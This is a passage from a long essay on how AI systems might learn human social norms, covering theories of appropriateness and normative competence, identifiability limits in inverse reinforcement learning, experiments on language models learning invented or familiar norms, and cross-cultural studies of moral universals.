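- A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. If someone could replace Alice's memories of handshakes with memories of bows, she would become more likely to bow, and the more memories they replaced, the likelier it would be.
- A sanction is anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval. It also influences third parties. When Alice tells Bob that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister doesn't hear, but Bob learns what people expect of prime ministers.
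- A norm exists where a conventional pattern of sanctions, shared across a large group of mostly strangers, encourages a behaviour or discourages the alternative.

People copy both how others act and what others punish. One person can rarely change a norm alone, because her behaviour adds only one precedent to the many that everyone else has already set. Leibo and colleagues explain this without the payoffs that Lewis's account needs or the reasons that Marmor's needs.

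The definition of a norm covers behaviour among strangers but not a household's own standards, such as keeping the mugs in the left-hand cupboard. The 2024 paper treats families and friends separately because what is appropriate between them depends on their shared history and one person can change it. A household robot would have to learn both kinds of standard, and it could disrupt the household's own standards much more easily than those that apply among strangers.

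Explicit norms are rules that people can state, such as laws and proverbs. Implicit norms are ones people can't state as rules, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, although people from the same culture mostly agree on particular cases. In the theory, a person has to recall an explicit norm to use it, much as a language model uses an instruction in its prompt. An implicit norm is more like something in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. With enough repetition, explicit norms become implicit, as when Celano's conventions become second nature.

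Leibo and colleagues claim that when implicit and explicit norms conflict, the implicit ones tend to win, and that implicit norms change through repetition but not reflection. Someone may argue herself out of a felt duty to give to the distant poor by noting that richer people don't give, but she can't argue herself into feeling comfortable with a stranger's face four inches from hers. If this is right, longer thought would leave many norms unchanged. That is awkward for Yudkowsky's proposal, although he also imagined people growing up together for longer, which would supply plenty of repetition.

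### Preferences as products of social life

Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that a person's reward function is fixed. Leibo and colleagues object that this leaves no room for someone who prefers rock music at one time and electronic music later. In their theory, preferences result from memories and circumstances. A woman who has spent years at rock concerts concludes that she is the kind of person who likes rock, and chooses it partly for that reason. If she makes new friends and goes to different concerts, her answer to "What kind of person am I?" can change, and so can her choices.

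Leibo and colleagues treat rationality the same way. People learn to list their options, work out the consequences and choose the option with the highest expected value, and some communities enforce this procedure. Economists, for example, reject papers that violate the axioms of expected utility. Other experts manage without the procedure. Leibo and colleagues cite a study of Hadza bow makers, who make effective hunting bows but did not know some of the design's trade-offs. Most explained their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way."

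The theory is meant to be simpler than its rivals because it needs only pattern completion, whereas rational-choice theories need both a drive to maximise and a utility function. This claim is hard to accept as it stands, because the pattern-completing network contains everything a person has absorbed from her culture, which is much more than most utility functions contain. Leibo and colleagues start with people who already have a culture, and they acknowledge that the theory explains less about where culture came from. Some preferences also don't look like products of social life. Alice's hunger enters the example as a memory, but she would get hungry in any society. Their formal definition of a convention-sensitive person requires that precedent could make any action less likely, but it is hard to believe that any number of precedents would persuade someone to leave her hand on a hot stove.

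The objection to a fixed reward function holds despite these problems. A system that kept the function fixed would make the same mistake as the robot whose owner lost her taste for tea. A modeller can let the function change over time, but then has to explain what changes it, and social influence is surely part of the explanation. A system that talks to people every day also influences what they prefer.

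### Why more thought may not bring agreement

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. This is the idea that rational people would eventually agree on one correct set of beliefs and values if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability, and were free from bias and coercion. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They think researchers can likewise drop the assumption of convergence and still have a workable approach to AI safety.

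Leibo and colleagues give several reasons for dropping the assumption that rational debate would lead people to agree. Many disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. People also disagree about what counts as a good argument. Some look to experiments, some to sacred texts and some to the wisdom of elders, and Leibo and colleagues regard these standards as norms that vary like any others. If so, there is no neutral standard for settling debates between communities. They also fear that any attempt to build a single vision of the good into AI would become coercive.

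The other reason, Leibo and colleagues argue, is that people can't tell from the inside which of their moral rules are shared by many cultures and which are particular to their own, because breaking either kind feels equally wrong and brings the same punishment. The political theorist Michael Walzer called the shared principles "thin" and the morality of a particular culture "thick."

The argument from persistent disagreement is weaker than it looks, because nobody has observed people under ideal conditions. University graduates who still disagree about abortion, for example, have not had unlimited time and information. Yudkowsky's proposal also doesn't need full agreement, since it acts only where people's wishes cohere. The analogy with geometry is imperfect too, because researchers can choose which geometry to study, whereas whether people would converge is an empirical question, as Leibo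 and colleagues accept.

The argument about thick and thin morality is a more serious objection, because it applies even to a plan that acts only on what people share. Somebody has to identify the shared part, and may mistake the customs of their own culture for it. But people can compare cultures. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that a rule that varies between societies for no apparent reason is probably silly. A system with good records from many societies might therefore distinguish shared norms from local customs better than any insider could.

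Leibo and colleagues prefer to ask how people who disagree can live together. In a working legislature, members with opposed values still debate, compromise and pass laws because they follow its norms. The researchers recommend giving AI systems more information about their context, letting communities customise the systems they use, updating the systems continually from feedback, and spreading decisions across many overlapping authorities. An assistant that helps comedians write jokes and one that answers technical support questions could then run on the same model but follow different standards.

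### Standards for roles and thick models of value

Some researchers share these doubts about preferences but want a more definite target than whatever a community currently approves. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should meet normative standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. Everyone with a stake in the role would negotiate and agree on the standards. For a cleaning robot, those people might include guests and neighbours as well as the owner. They could agree that the robot must not record private conversations even if they agreed about little else.

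*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick models of value", which represent values with more structure than a utility function or plain text. The structure is supposed to help a system distinguish lasting values from passing preferences and apply those values in new situations. The paper also proposes aligning institutions as well as AI systems, because a system that faithfully serves a company can still do harm if the company's goals conflict with other people's.

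For the user who says he wants honesty but keeps choosing flattery, a thick model might record honesty as something he values and flattery as something he merely enjoys. Under role standards, the system would follow the standards agreed for an adviser, which could require honesty whatever this user valued. Role standards therefore require less insight into each person, but they depend on a fair negotiation, and guests and neighbours may have little say. Thick models depend on a sound way of separating values from wants, which will often be hard to do if Leibo and colleagues are right that the same social process produces both.

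### When the group enforces something bad

A system that learns whatever norms a group enforces will also learn the unjust ones. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that people once considered slavery appropriate, and that appropriateness has no neat relation to moral goodness. They also cite research showing that women are asked to do necessary but unrewarding tasks at work more often than men are, and agree more often. An AI office assistant that learned from this pattern might keep asking the same woman to take the minutes. A normatively competent system could make matters worse, because in Hadfield's account it also learns what it should punish.

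Hadfield replies that terrible value systems are a human problem, which engineers can't solve by choosing better values to put into machines. She thinks doing that would be undemocratic and wouldn't last. People also change norms through institutions such as courts, elections and public argument. A system aligned with these institutions would not have to treat today's norms as final.

This answer is reasonable for a society where people can contest its norms, but much less reassuring where they can't. Leibo and colleagues point out that a sense of what is appropriate can suppress political discussion and so hide how unpopular an authoritarian government is. A system that enforced that norm would help silence people who might have changed it. To refuse to enforce it, the system would need a standard from outside the group, such as Marmor's non-conventional ban on torture or the minimum standards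 that Kazeev and Phan propose. Hadfield is right that somebody has to choose such a standard, but deciding to follow local institutions is also a moral choice.

### Who decides which group counts

Most people belong to several groups. A nurse may answer to her hospital, her church, her union and the law, and an AI system working with her would have to know whose norms applied. Hadfield replies that societies already have ways to settle this. For example, a country's laws apply to immigrants as soon as they arrive, and other rules govern how far their religious practices can depart from local custom. Leibo and colleagues propose a similar division of authority, in which the underlying model's provider maintains basic safety limits and other developers adapt the model to particular communities.

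These arrangements help within a country whose courts most people accept. They help less when two countries claim authority over the same system, or when a group disputes the court's right to decide. Leibo and colleagues discuss a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The baker's community and the couple's would judge the refusal differently, so whoever decides which community the baker's AI assistant should follow takes a side. Overlapping authorities may make such decisions easier to challenge, but someone still has to make them.

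Powerful AI systems might also influence the institutions they are supposed to follow. Someone at Hadfield's talk worried that institutions run largely by machines could drift away from what people want. Hadfield answered that following an institution doesn't imply a right to take part in it, and she favours using juries of ordinary people to judge what AI systems do. But following and taking part may be hard to separate in practice, because if a million AI agents enforce a norm, they supply a large share of the punishment that holds it in place, whether or not they have a vote.

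### Whether the capacity for norms is the stable background

Hadfield's claim that people could join any community at any point in history suggests that something stays the same. If norms had nothing in common across societies, a newcomer wouldn't know what to look for. Leibo and colleagues offer some evidence for a shared capacity. They cite studies in which, by the age of two or three, children react negatively to people who break norms, and they think that some sanctions, such as ostracism, may be nearly universal. Hadfield also describes a shared norm, saying that in the hunter-gatherer groups researchers know about, anyone who is in camp when there is food gets to eat. A defender of the fixed target could say that the theory still leaves one, which is whatever human groups share beneath their changing norms.

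Leibo and colleagues can accept most of this. They hold that the content of norms varies, but that researchers can study, with the same rigour everywhere, how people learn norms and resolve conflicts. If people's capacity to do these things is stable, a system would know to observe how people express disapproval, who copies whom, and whom people consult when they disagree. It would still have to learn which side of the road to drive on and whether to smoke the feathers, just as a child with the human capacity for language still has to learn the word for milk.

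Even the signs of disapproval are partly conventional. An offensive hand gesture is a sanction only among people who recognise it as offensive, so a system would have to learn some of a group's conventions before it could infer the rest. A child has a human body and human emotions, which make a parent's anger hard to miss. An AI system would have to get that help from human writing or from its designers.

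## Whether behaviour can show which norm is in force

A newcomer without a human upbringing would have to learn a group's norms largely by watching people. But people's behaviour depends on their wants, their mistakes and the norms around them, and an observer sees only the combined result.

### Values and mistakes

In the choice model from the case for a fixed target, an owner who picks tea over coffee 88 per cent of the time could have any β (the reliability of her choices) and any difference in value between the two drinks, as long as the two numbers multiply to 2.

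| Value of tea minus value of coffee | β | Chance of choosing tea | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | She prefers tea and usually picks what she prefers |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | Her preference for tea is half as strong, but she chooses more reliably |
| −2 | −1 | 0.88 | She prefers coffee and usually picks the drink she likes less |

A robot would bring tea in the first two cases, although the difference between them could matter if there were hot water for only one cup and her brother wanted coffee. In the third case it should bring coffee. Observing ten thousand more mornings at the same 88 per cent rate would not help the robot tell which of the three cases it is in.

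Mindermann and Armstrong showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that observation alone gives a robot no grounds for rejecting the third explanation, which most people would dismiss as absurd. They divide a person into a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns those numbers into behaviour and includes all her biases and slips. They assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Even then, every possible reward function fits her behaviour, because one can always pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces that behaviour anyway.

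Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Three explanations turn out to be very short:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- Whatever she does is worth 1 to her and everything else is worth 0, and she always does what is worth most.
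- Whatever she does is worth −1 to her and everything else is worth 0, and she always does what is worth least.

Each of these needs only a description of her behaviour and a few lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, because any explanation must contain enough information to compute her behaviour. A sensible account of her would have to contain more, since a full account of someone's values and errors includes the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

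Even if a researcher found the sensible account, reversing both its values and its planner would give a rival account of about the same length. The woman who prefers coffee but keeps choosing tea is a specific case of this reversal.

The result about reversed values is very secure, since it requires only a programming language in which negation is easy to write. The claim that the sensible account is longer than the silly ones is a conjecture, which Mindermann and Armstrong support with examples of bias and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. Program length also depends on the language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible account was a single character, but they would already need to know that account to do so.

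### Assumptions that restore an answer

People constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and their judgements often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these "normative assumptions". A system that infers values from behaviour would need some too.

A single assumption about what the owner wants can rule out some explanations of her behaviour. Suppose the robot assumes that she doesn't want to scald her mouth, and sees her choose warm tea over scalding tea 98 per cent of the time. Then β must be positive, which rules out the explanation that she prefers coffee. If the robot also assumes that avoiding a scald is worth 2 to her, β must be 2, because a β of 2 and a gap of 2 give 98 per cent. The gap between tea and coffee is then 1. All of this assumes that she chooses between temperatures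 as reliably as between drinks.

The assumption about scalding comes from the shared human needs that de Font-Reaulx relies on, so a stable background of needs would help a system even if those needs determined few customs. But many assumptions about rationality are less widely shared. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Observers would surely also disagree about whether a man who gives his savings to a cousin is being foolish or doing his duty.

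Later work measures how much a given assumption leaves open. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) treats a model of behaviour as a function *f* from reward functions to behaviour. The model determines the reward function "up to" a set of transformations *T* when

f(R₁) = f(R₂) if and only if R₂ = t(R₁) for some t in T

In the tea example, a robot that is given β can learn only the gap between the two values, so *T* contains only the addition of a constant. If the robot is told only that β is positive, *T* also includes multiplication by any positive number. The robot can then infer which drink to bring, but not how strong the preference is. If β could be negative, *T* also includes multiplication by negative numbers, and the robot can't infer the ranking either.

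The assumed model of behaviour may also be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard this as practically unavoidable because the relation between people's preferences and their behaviour is too complex for a simple model. They give exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before a system draws faulty conclusions about rewards. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to improve the models, adding detail by hand and learning the model from data. Mindermann and Armstrong mention an early attempt to learn the model, which starts by assuming that people are roughly rational and then adjusts to fit what they do. Mindermann and Armstrong's own result implies that the attempt had to start from some such assumption.

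### When values and norms both affect a choice

Someone who splits money evenly may care about fairness, or may expect trouble from an uneven split. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, tried to separate these motives in a simulation of the ultimatum game. A proposer demands part of a sum of 1,000 and offers the rest to a responder. If the responder rejects the split, neither gets anything.

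Each simulated proposer took a weighted average of two demands, with fixed weights. One demand suited its own balance of wealth and fairness. The other was its estimate of the norm, halfway between the lowest demand that responders had rejected and the highest they had accepted.

Suppose responders have rejected a demand for 700 and accepted one for 600, so the norm appears to be 650. Ines would demand 550 based on her values alone. She gives those values half the weight and the apparent norm the other half, so she demands 0.5 × 550 + 0.5 × 650 = 600. Tom would demand 500 based on his values alone, but he gives them a third of the weight and the apparent norm two thirds, so he also demands 600. An observer can't yet tell them apart. If a responder then rejects 600, the apparent norm drops to 600, and Ines demands 575 while Tom demands about 567.

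The observer in the simulation knew this formula and had to find only two numbers for each proposer. It tried 19,392 combinations. After four rounds or fewer, an average of 69 combinations fitted equally well, and after ten rounds the observer found a unique answer in only 57 per cent of cases. When it also played the responder, accepting or rejecting new demands to create unfamiliar situations, the figure rose to 87 per cent, with about eight extra interactions. When it asked what the proposer would have demanded if an earlier response had gone the other way, the figure was 84 per cent, with about two questions.

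Real people might answer such hypothetical questions badly, and the simulated proposers' values never changed. Still, even with the correct model and no other distractions, an observer that only watched could not separate values from norms nearly half the time. It did much better when it could vary the circumstances.

### Telling a norm from a habit

Suppose everyone in a household takes their shoes off at the door. If this is a norm, a guest who keeps his shoes on will annoy people, but nobody will mind if it is only a habit. A robot can compare the two explanations with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what it sees if there is a norm divided by the probability of the same observations if there is only a habit.

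If everyone would take their shoes off every time under either explanation, the likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing a thousand pairs of shoes at the door doesn't change the robot's belief about which explanation is right. An observer has the same problem when trying to tell plus from quus by watching only sums for which both give the same answer.

Perfect conformity can be evidence of a norm if people follow norms more regularly than habits. For example, if people forgot 1 per cent of the time under a norm and 5 per cent of the time under a habit, a hundred entries without a lapse would favour the norm by about 62 to 1. But the robot would have to know those rates, and some habits are as regular as any norm.

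Reactions to deviations are usually more informative. Suppose people sanction 30 per cent of deviations from a norm, and something that looks like a sanction, such as a frown about something else, follows 1 per cent of deviations from a mere habit.

| What the robot sees | Probability under a norm | Probability under a habit | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deviation, with a sanction | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 |
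| One deviation, without a sanction | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Five deviations, without a sanction | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Five deviations without a sanction, then one with | 0.050 | 0.0095 | 5.3 |

If the robot starts with even odds, five unpunished deviations reduce the probability of a norm to about 15 per cent, and one frown at the sixth raises it to 84 per cent. A single sanction shifts the odds almost as far as ten unpunished deviations do in the opposite direction.

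These figures assume that the robot notices every sanction, but people often express disapproval by going quiet, which a robot can miss. If it noticed only one sanction in three, it would see one after 10 per cent of deviations from a norm, and five deviations without a visible sanction should reduce the ratio only to 0.62. A robot that wrongly assumed it noticed every sanction would still calculate 0.18, and would dismiss real norms too easily.

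When almost everyone obeys a norm, a robot has very few violations to learn from. It could test a supposed norm by breaking it and watching how people react. That might be acceptable for a norm about taking off shoes indoors, but breaking a vase to find out whether people mind would do too much damage. Asking people "What would you do if a guest kept his shoes on?" avoids the damage, provided that they can predict their own reactions.

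The robot also has to recognise what counts as a deviation. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes two people who see someone in pain. One calls a nurse, and the other rushes over to hold the person's hand. Their actions look different, but both follow a norm of attending to people in pain. An observer who recorded only their movements might conclude that one of them had broken a norm, or that no norm existed.

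Arnold and colleagues also imagine a shop where a trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to an agent, and where getting caught stealing costs the agent $100. Buying the trinket is worth $60 − $30 = $30. If the chance of getting caught is 5 per cent, stealing it is worth $60 − 0.05 × $100 = $55. Agents that maximise reward will steal, and a system that learns only from what they do will learn to steal too. The evidence of a norm against stealing is what happens to the few who get caught. Arnold and colleagues conclude that AI systems need explicit ethical and legal principles that people can inspect and correct. Such principles would help people correct a system that had learned the wrong norm, but somebody would still have to work out which norm was right.

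### Agents that assume shared norms

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that start by assuming the others may all be following one set of norms while pursuing their own interests. Each agent then tries to work out what those norms are.

The agents live in a simulated world with apples, a river and marked territories. They are rewarded for eating apples, which grow back more slowly as the river becomes polluted. A prohibition might forbid taking apples from someone else's territory. An obligation might require an agent in the cleaner role to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 per cent polluted. Experienced agents start with strong beliefs in a set of norms, while newcomers start out doubting every norm.

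A newcomer learns which norm is in force by comparing what an agent does with what it would do under each candidate norm. Suppose an agent would take a nearby apple 90 per cent of the time if no norm forbade it, and 5 per cent if one did. If it walks past the apple, the likelihood ratio in favour of the norm is 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5. Three agents that walk past give a ratio of about 857, enough to raise the probability of the norm from 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, even if nobody breaks the norm or punishes anyone.

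Compliance is informative here because the agents give up a reward to comply. The newcomer knows that apples are rewarding, so it needs some explanation for why agents leave them alone. Taking off one's shoes takes almost no effort, so the newcomer could infer much less about the household from it. The method also depends on knowing what the others want. If the newcomer were unsure whether they liked those apples, a norm and a dislike would explain the same behaviour, which is the problem Mindermann and Armstrong describe.

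Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that their agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn norms from sanctions by trial and error. The norms survived while experienced agents "died" and newcomers replaced them. Groups that began with different beliefs could also settle on shared norms, partly by trying out norms they thought might exist.

Those results are impressive, but the agents had a lot of help. Their designers gave them a language of possible rules that contained the right ones, and each agent assumed that the others already knew the norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also define a norm by how often agents comply with it, not by how they respond to violations. An agent built this way could mistake a universal habit for a norm. It might then start complying and make the supposed norm more firmly established, as with the household that adopted the robot's mistake about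 the mugs.

### Learning invented norms

*Reading the Room* (October 2026) tested whether language models could find an enforced norm among other people's habits. Hadfield, a co-author, is a leading proponent of normative competence, and the results support her view that AI developers have neglected this ability. The experiments' methods therefore deserve a close look.

The researchers used 48 arbitrary norms so that models could not rely on their training data. Some set the format of a message, such as requiring a check mark or exactly three paragraphs. Others required invented words, such as "gramblix" at the start of a message or "drendal" in place of every "and".

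Two background agents running on GPT-5 Nano knew the norm and followed it. A newcomer running on Gemma 3 4B, a small model, did not know it. All three discussed 50 difficult multiple-choice questions, with three rounds of debate on each. If the newcomer's message followed the norm, the background agents shared their reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. Otherwise, they replied "No response." without explanation. The newcomer only watched at first, then took part increasingly often as the questions went on.

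In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates to help it. It largely failed to learn the norms, even when a version of Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, took its place. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 per cent. The researchers then added a separate "normative module" that edited the newcomer's draft before it went out.

| Module | How it worked | How well it followed norms |
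|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrote the draft to resemble the background agents' messages | Best on average, at 61 per cent |
| Infer + Edit | Wrote down a rule, then edited the draft to fit it | 63 per cent with Gemma 4 31B, 12 per cent with GPT-5 Nano and 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B |
| Contrastive | Compared the background agents' messages with ones they had refused to answer | Very well on some norms and never on many others |
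| Theory of Mind | Estimated what each background agent believed the norm to be | Especially well on norms about symbols |

The most successful module worked without identifying the norm. In a smaller test on six norms, adding a further layer of reasoning about beliefs about beliefs raised the Theory of Mind module's rate only from 20.0 to 21.1 per cent.

Some of the failures were probably in carrying out a norm rather than learning it. Modules inserted symbols and fixed phrases correctly 61 per cent of the time, but only 17 per cent when a word had to appear an exact number of times. A model could know such a rule and still miscount. Other failures are harder to explain this way. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit began messages with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time when that was the norm, although the two rules are otherwise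 identical. The paper also gives two different averages for some norms, such as 79 and 55 per cent for the check mark, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

### Copying habits along with the norm

The researchers next gave individual background agents habits that nobody enforced. In one community, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, and the habits were a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module wrote a rule that required all four. In another case, the norm was a star, but the Contrastive module wrote down "velmish" instead. Modules that followed the norm more often also tended to copy more habits. The two that looked for sanctions or beliefs were somewhat better at leaving habits out, but they still copied many.

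In principle this should have been an easy problem, because the background agents refused every message that broke the norm. If one of them left out the other's star and still got a reply, the star could not be required. In the shoes example, five unpunished deviations gave a ratio of 0.18 because only 30 per cent of deviations were sanctioned. When every violation is sanctioned, a single unpunished deviation rules the norm out. A newcomer that had copied all four markers could also have dropped them one at a time and found the norm in at most four messages. The paper recommends systems that ask whether a message would still have been refused without a particular feature, but its modules had no way to plan such tests.

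Finally, the researchers limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave some background agents habits that would take up much of that space, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. The newcomer and its module both knew about the limit but did not become more selective. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply with nearly every module, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in the modules.

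Human children also copy pointless actions, often because they mistake the actions for norms. But *Reading the Room* cites a study in which preschoolers copied fewer irrelevant actions when copying had a downside. Children seem to already have some expectations about which actions matter, and these may help people join unfamiliar groups.

The paper concludes that current AI systems are good at mimicry but cannot identify enforced norms. That goes further than its evidence. Most of the models were small, and every experiment had only one newcomer and used the same set of exam questions. A stronger model that could choose its own tests might do much better. The copying is well documented, though, and the written rules show that it was not just clumsy editing.

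### Predicting familiar norms

Language models do far better with norms that appear in their training data. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. A group of 555 Americans rated how appropriate these were from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings per scenario, and GPT-4.5 estimated the average ratings. Its estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation between scenarios, and its error of 0.68 points was smaller than any participant's. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each had a smaller error than at least 98 per cent of participants.

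The comparison favours the models because they were estimating an average, whereas each participant gave a personal rating. A woman who thinks eating on a bus is fine may know that most people disapprove. Strimling and colleagues argue, plausibly, that ratings of appropriateness are mostly estimates of a shared standard, but they agree that researchers should test people on the same task as the models.

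GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while people rated it at 6.43, probably because they were thinking of hymns and prayers. All four models rated mumbling at the movies too low, although mumbling is the considerate way to talk there. The models tended to err in the same direction, so averaging several models would not be enough to remove the errors.

The models are much weaker at estimating how norms differ between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. All four models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting of a given behaviour.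 The average correlation between their estimates and the survey ratings was between 0.23 and 0.33.

Prompts in local languages helped only a little, and no model reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia when prompted in either English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, the models' answers were closer to those they gave for the United States than to those they gave for most other countries. The models did best on kissing and flirting and badly on ordinary acts such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, which would mean that the models are most accurate about norms people have already described.

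### Why familiar norms are easier than new ones

People have written a great deal about what is rude on a bus. Much of that writing, in complaints, advice columns and novels, describes sanctions as well as behaviour. A model trained on it has therefore seen reactions to a great many deviations, often with an explanation of what the offender did wrong, and only has to recall this material to predict an American rating. For an invented norm, the model has only a few refusals to learn from, and no explanation of them.

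The odds from the shoes example show how different the two tasks are. If a model gives a new norm a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each sanction multiplies the odds by 30, two sanctions raise the probability to 47 per cent and three raise it to 96 per cent. Three sanctions would be enough if the model knew which feature of its message each one was for. But a message has a length, a tone, a layout and hundreds of words, and "No response." could be a reaction to any of them. The models in *Reading the Room* often ended up copying everything the background agents did.

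The model starts by assigning a familiar norm a probability close to 100 per cent, which makes it accurate as long as the norm stays in force. If it starts with a 99 per cent probability that people object to something, it has to observe 14 unpunished deviations before that probability falls below 50 per cent. A model that learned its norms from old writing could therefore go on enforcing a custom for some time after people had dropped it.

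## How far human norms have stayed the same

A language model that keeps enforcing abandoned customs is a serious problem only if people abandon customs often, such as every few years. Whether a norm lasts is a separate question from whether societies share it.

### Moral rules in 60 societies

If any norms are common to all societies, rules that help people live and work together are good candidates. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) predicted that every society would approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. They tested this on 60 societies, including the Maasai and the Scottish Highlanders, using an archive of anthropologists' writings called the Human Relations Area Files. They included a society only if the archive held at least 1,200 pages about it and a trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year.

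The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, and coders marked whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of the 962 verdicts, 961 were favourable. The exception concerned the Chuuk, a Pacific people. An ethnographer reported that they admired open theft because it showed the thief was not intimidated. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk presented respect for property as good.

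| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval, out of 60 | Some of what counted |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | Not stealing, at least from one's own group |
| Helping family | 47 | Caring for a frail relative, avenging a relative's death |
| Helping one's group | 44 | Going to war for the group, adopting local conventions |
| Reciprocity | 43 | Returning favours, taking revenge, forgiving people who apologise |
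| Respecting superiors | 35 | Obedience, proper forms of address |
| Bravery | 32 | Withstanding pain, taking risks to help others |
| Fairness | 9 | Dividing things equally, or according to what each person contributed |

The low numbers may reflect gaps in the ethnographies rather than disapproval in the remaining societies, since coders found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs. But a lack of evidence doesn't show that those societies approved. If 28 per cent of the world's societies condemned the fair division of disputed goods, a random sample of nine would still miss all of them about one time in twenty (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). A random sample of 54, the number for property, would have the same chance of missing every exception if only about 5 per cent of societies were exceptions. The data therefore leave much more room for exceptions on fairness than on property.

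The coding also made findings of disapproval unlikely. One example of helping family was "being a loving mother", a phrase an ethnographer would probably not use for something people condemned. A paragraph that merely mentioned "property rights" counted as approval.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies. They listed words for each of the seven values and its opposite, then used software to count how often those words appeared in ethnographers' accounts of morality. They had to leave out some words, such as "own", which also appears in phrases like "her own family". They again found most of the seven values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and between ways of getting food.

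The extra societies make it less likely that the first result was an accident of sampling. But the two studies share a theory, an archive and an author, and the software counted the ethnographers' English words, not the words people used to judge one another. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in punishing gods in 15 cultures, warns that similar research on coded ethnographies suffers from missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes.

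Neither study can show that these values lasted. Curry and colleagues used texts published between 1704 and 2009 but did not compare earlier and later accounts of the same society.

### What a shared rule leaves open

A robot could not work out how to divide a cake just from people's agreement that fairness is good. In a comment published with the article by Curry and colleagues, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. If the pair had earned $12, an equal split would give them $6 each, and a split in proportion to work would give them $9 and $3. The player who had done more work thought the proportional split was fairer, and the other player preferred the equal one. Both splits would count as fairness in the 60-society study.

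Reciprocity covers even sharper disagreements, because it includes both revenge and forgiveness. Curry and colleagues cite earlier research on 168 societies, 90 of which considered vengeance by a kin group legitimate, including 38 that considered it a duty. The other 78 did not consider it legitimate. A system that had learned only that people everywhere value reciprocity could not determine whether an injured man's brothers ought to retaliate.

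People can also share two values and rank them differently. Another commentator, the philosopher David Wong, gives an example from one tradition. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness over his father when the two conflict. Curry and colleagues had the impression that family came before group in some societies and after it in others, but they recorded only whether a value was present.

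One of their examples of helping one's group was adopting local conventions, which differ between societies. A society that drives on the left and one that drives on the right could therefore both provide evidence for the same universal value.

Societies sometimes agree on particular cases. In an older study that Curry and colleagues list, people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia broadly agreed on how far to tolerate various antisocial acts and how much official punishment each deserved. But the archive studies mostly found agreement about which subjects matter. A newcomer could expect a society to have norms about ownership and family, but would still have to learn who may own what and which relatives come first.

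### Everyday norms over twenty years

Repeating a survey gives more direct evidence of persistence. Between 2000 and 2003, the psychologist Michele Gelfand and her colleagues asked people in many countries how appropriate they considered ordinary acts such as singing in a library. In 2023 and 2024, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues repeated these questions as part of a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025).

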